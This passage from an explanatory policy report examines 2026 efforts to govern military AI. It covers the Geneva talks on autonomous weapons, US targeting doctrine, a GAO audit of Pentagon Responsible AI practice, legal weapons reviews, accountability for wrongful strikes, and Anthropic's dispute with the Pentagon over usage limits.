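By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. They included 70 of the treaty's 128 parties, which is a majority, but decisions require consensus. At the November review conference in Geneva, the main resistance came from Russia, the United States and Israel, which did not want the future instrument to be binding, according to *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

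The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

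ABC Color described the outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both descriptions are defensible, because the group will draft an instrument without knowing whether it will be legally binding. Van Rooijen said that postponing binding rules "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

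The ICRC also pointed to a vote in October, when the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states in support. Unlike the Geneva group, the committee can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states. A yes vote there also commits a state to less, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The 163 votes show that most governments want rules, but the states with the most advanced weapons may not follow them, and a treaty without those states would not cover many of the relevant weapons. Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW could answer that the ban on anti-personnel mines also began without the largest military powers. Several delegations, including South Africa and India, warned against splitting the subject between forums.

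### American doctrine and the person in the loop

While its diplomats discussed control and human judgement, the United States was revising its joint targeting doctrine. The April 2026 doctrine foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

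The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The order to update Directive 3000.09 came two months later, so the department had described its goal before it revised the rules for reaching it.

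The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can describe current practice without contradicting the doctrine, but it offers limited reassurance. The department decides which decisions are critical, and software can determine a lot before a critical decision is made, such as which of a thousand sites an analyst looks at. The official also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is true only if AI is defined narrowly, because Patriot in its automatic mode can already engage a target without its operator.

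If the forecast comes true, little would change for the ship, because its defences already fire unless someone stops them. Over the town, an attack could go ahead because a supervisor was distracted or busy with another drone, whereas now it cannot happen unless the supervisor acts. The doctrine as Bloomberg describes it does not distinguish between these situations. A version that allowed AI to initiate attacks only on incoming weapons would be much easier to justify.

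### Software that only recommends

The American doctrine covers the whole process of choosing targets, including decision-support systems. The Geneva text covers only autonomous weapons, because the group's mandate was limited to them. Its definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, which excludes software that only gives an officer a list of targets.

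The exclusion for targets that people have determined themselves removes the remaining cases from the definition. If an officer approves a building that software proposed, and a missile flies to its coordinates, a person has formally determined the target and the missile counts as an ordinary one. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation argued during the debate on the definition that what matters is who determines the target, because by then a human has already made the critical judgement. That argument is reasonable for a gunner who picks out a tank, but doubtful for the Australian commander with ninety seconds, who determined the target only in the sense of agreeing to it. The strike on the school in Minab would also fall outside the definition, even if software proved to have played a large part in it.

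There are practical reasons to leave such software out. It ranges from programs that propose targets to programs that merge maps, and defining it all would have taken states longer than the ten years they needed to define an autonomous weapon. Existing law also still applies to every strike, whatever software suggested it.

Two non-binding initiatives do cover decision-support systems, because they deal with military AI as a whole. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses. Armed forces should train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

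The other initiative is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action", which calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI and says that people remain responsible for its effects. The United States endorsed the Blueprint but China did not, and neither country joined the declaration from the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

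Unlike the Geneva text, both initiatives address the person who approves a recommendation. The Declaration's request for training against automation bias addresses the right problem, although the evidence is mixed on which training works. But neither initiative sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, so a government could endorse both and still ask an officer to approve a target every twenty seconds. Neither requires a check by someone with other sources of information.

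## Do institutions do what the frameworks ask?

Declarations and directives matter only if national institutions test the software, train its users, keep records and investigate mistakes. Some of the most detailed public evidence on whether they do comes from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, spent two years examining how the Pentagon applies its own principles for AI, and published its report on 14 October 2026.

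### Ten officials on ten projects

The Pentagon calls its approach Responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, under the plan a central office writes the guidance, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The tenets have less force than a formal Pentagon instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that they signal what the department wants done.

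From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed officials from ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in using the system in operations? | Six had, four had not |
| Did the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Would somebody continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
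| Did guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |

A team that looks for risks should usually find some, so the first answer is less alarming than it sounds. The four offices that had found none may deserve more attention, although some projects were at an early stage. Accounts of the second answer differ slightly. KJZZ reports that requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirement matched them. Neither version means that the requirements contradicted the tenets. For example, a contract that specified only range and accuracy would match none of them, and it would give the supplier no contractual reason to build in monitoring. The third answer is the most worrying, since officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system have probably not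 arranged staff or money for monitoring.

The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of them. GAO warned that the results do not represent the department as a whole. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The officials were also describing their own projects. The survey shows that these gaps existed in several parts of the department, but not how common they are or whether any particular system is unsafe. It also took place before the January 2026 strategy that called for an "AI-first" force, so it cannot show that strategy's effects.

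GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the council through which the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. Officials from four of the organisations said the council could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in the survey, the Marine Corps complained that it could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models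 came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents defining the central office's role were still drafts in June 2024. In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon, like other agencies GAO examined, was not yet systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

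The Pentagon agreed by email to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Its leaders have a case for spending less effort on such bodies. Secretary Hegseth said in January that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), Mapes, a senior official in the central office, said that moving the office under the department's technology chief had helped it deliver faster. Committees can waste time, but the services missed this one, and seven salaries are a small expense next to the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon's 2026 budget plans set aside for autonomy and AI.

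### What Congress can see

Under a law whose text appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, Congress also requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

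The notice may arrive after forces have started using the weapon, and it covers only waivers. Congress gets no such notice when a weapon is exempt from senior review or passes it quickly. Faster approvals could therefore reduce what Congress learns. If a revised directive dropped senior review for a class of drones, the department would have nothing to waive, and notices about those drones would stop even though officials were checking less. Congress would hear about the revision, but not about each weapon it exempted.

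The Senate's draft of the next defence bill, as it stood in June, would go further. It would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Incident reports would be more useful than waiver notices because they would show how a weapon had behaved. The draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define that phrase. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. That is a good argument against writing technical limits into law, but a duty to report incidents would not go out of date so easily.

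The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will test how much influence Congress has. Under a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders are to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and choose a commander by 7 January, and the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the required legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo. A new combatant command needs legislation, so delegation could not replace Congress completely, but it could let much of the work begin before Congress had set any conditions.

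A single command could make responsibility clearer. Representative Don Bacon complained in 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of leaders but too little clarity about "who is responsible for what", and a four-star commander would be an obvious person to question after a failure. But according to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and at scale. None of the milestones reported so far concerns independent testing or preventing civilian harm.

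### Legal review of software that keeps changing

More than 170 states belong to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires them to review new weapons, but fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. The second figure, cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), is from 2019 and may be out of date. It may also be too low, because states tend to keep reviews secret. After the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent governments a questionnaire, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) could describe the procedures of only nine countries. The United States and Israel review weapons too, although neither has joined the treaty.

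The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, so a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can conduct the review. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review AI properly without access to technical experts. Even experts may be unable to explain why a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians in tests, in which case its success may be luck. A reviewer who is not satisfied can restrict the system to defence or to predictable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse approval.

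States also disagree about which systems need a review. Buchan argues that Lavender and similar Israeli programs are "means of warfare", which the treaty covers, because they help people choose targets. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under that policy, software such as Maven would need a review only if the lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon.

Another problem is that software can change after lawyers have approved it. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Britain promises a new review after any change in use or capability. Buchan thinks only a material change should require one. For example, a program that defends a state's own networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack an enemy's, but a drone would not need one just because it had become lighter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats retraining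 that changes a system's behaviour as a reason to review it again.

Buchan's test is sensible for changes whose effects are obvious, but retraining often has effects nobody intended. An update that helps a drone find camouflaged rocket launchers might also make it more likely to attack buses, and a lawyer could not tell this from a description of the update. A workable rule would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and send the system back to the lawyers if its errors change by more than an agreed amount. This would still miss mistakes the tests did not cover.

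In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) found that the Pentagon's planning rules for software give weak guidance or none on when to retrain an AI model, how to trace its versions and what to do when its performance declines. They traced an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the rules, which worked reasonably well for cybersecurity and for delivering software in stages. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to interpret those documents itself. Because the AI programme was invented, the study cannot show how often real offices overcome these problems by themselves.

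Reviewers also depend on suppliers, who may hold most of the performance data. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) warns that contracts and trade secrets can prevent suppliers from sharing this data. Ministries could address this when they buy a system by requiring access to test results and notice of every update. SIPRI (2026) argues that procurement can enforce legal duties only if states design it to do so, and finds that states are now changing procurement to adopt military AI faster.

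### Britain, Australia, Israel and China

Britain and Australia do not seem to have a survey comparable to GAO's. Britain's Ministry of Defence has had an ethics panel for AI since 2021, and describes the panel's role in *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The panel can examine and challenge policy, which is useful, but the ministry's report on its own work cannot replace an outside audit of particular projects.

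Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026. According to The Cove, no published doctrine yet sets the standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. An investigator could therefore apply the general law, but would have no agreed procedure to compare the commander's actions with.

Israel's army has rejected the published error rates and review times for Lavender as "baseless in fact". The Cove argues that if the critics are right, the army's procedures were inadequate, and that if the army is right, they may have been adequate but lack documentation that could withstand an independent review. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct without the records. China is not among the nine countries in SIPRI's compendium, but it may still conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires of it.

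### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The official is right about who must obey the law, but it is harder to say who can be punished when a strike goes wrong.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine works badly when software makes the mistake, because there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly believed a wrong recommendation may not have committed one either. A court could still examine the commander's own decision to attack.

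A commander who keeps using a system after several reports that it mistakes lorries for rocket launchers is much easier to blame than one who has received no reports. Poor monitoring can therefore protect commanders from punishment as well as endanger civilians. The "should have known" standard limits this protection, but a prosecutor would have to show what proper monitoring would have revealed. Three officials told GAO that they did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, and a lack of monitoring could matter in court.

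A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty. But an honest mistake may not be a violation if the attackers took all feasible precautions, so an inquiry would have to establish which checks were feasible and whether anyone made them. The state that carried out the attack usually runs that inquiry, and victims seldom have access to an outside court that can force it to hand over evidence.

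*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes logging each approval against a named officer, along with the data behind each attack. The Cove suggests a record after every strike that used an AI recommendation, including the model, its confidence score and the checks that people made. Together with what investigators would need to reconstruct the decision, this suggests keeping:

- the exact version of the software, in a form that investigators can run again
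- the data it used, with the source and the date of the last check
- what the operator and commander saw, and how long they had to consider it
- the orders and limits in force, and the name of each person who approved the attack.

Even a complete log of this kind would omit information the system didn't use. In the Minab case, the evidence against striking the target was reportedly in a separate database. Investigators have to search for such evidence elsewhere, which takes time and access that outsiders rarely have.

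By 26 November, almost nine months after that strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Without them, the public cannot tell whether the investigators had the necessary records, whom they held responsible or what they recommended, and other armed forces that use similar software cannot learn from the case. The inquiry may still have been sound, and the department may have learned from it. Governments can publish such findings even when they embarrass an ally. In 2004, Britain released its critical report on the Tornado that an American Patriot battery had shot down the year before.

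### Can a supplier act as a check?

In 2026 the American company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the government refused any restrictions. The refusal was consistent with the Pentagon's January strategy, which GAO says calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

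The government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, The Cove reports, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings could survive because the designations rest on different laws. Neither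 ruling settles whether suppliers ought to set such limits.

One argument for letting developers refuse certain uses of their models is that they may know better than their customers where a model fails. Unlike an inquiry, a refusal can also come before anyone is hurt. Suppliers are also outside the chain of command, which has some value when the Pentagon's own Responsible AI office has filled three of its ten posts and Congress hears of waivers only after they are granted.

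The case against supplier restrictions is mainly about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a supplier that could veto lawful operations would be making military policy. A commander also needs to know that software will not stop working during a battle because its maker objects to the mission. The appeals court's concern about influence over the models is reasonable in this respect. Legal reviewers have a similar concern about any supplier that can change a system after approval. But a contract could ban remote changes without requiring the supplier to permit every lawful use.

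A supplier can enforce limits only if it knows how the customer uses its product. Claude reportedly helped American forces in the first day's attacks on Iran, but The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, it had played in the Minab strike. The limits Anthropic sought would probably not have prevented that strike, because they concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and people had formally approved the target in Minab.

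The Pentagon could learn some of what suppliers know, without giving them a veto, by requiring them to disclose the conditions in which their models are unreliable. Its testers and lawyers could then turn those disclosures into limits on use. Broader questions, such as whether AI may select people as targets, are better suited to legislation. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could write the central role of human decisions into law. Until it does, a company that believes a use is unsafe can refuse to sell, but the armed forces can buy from a competitor that asks for no limits.
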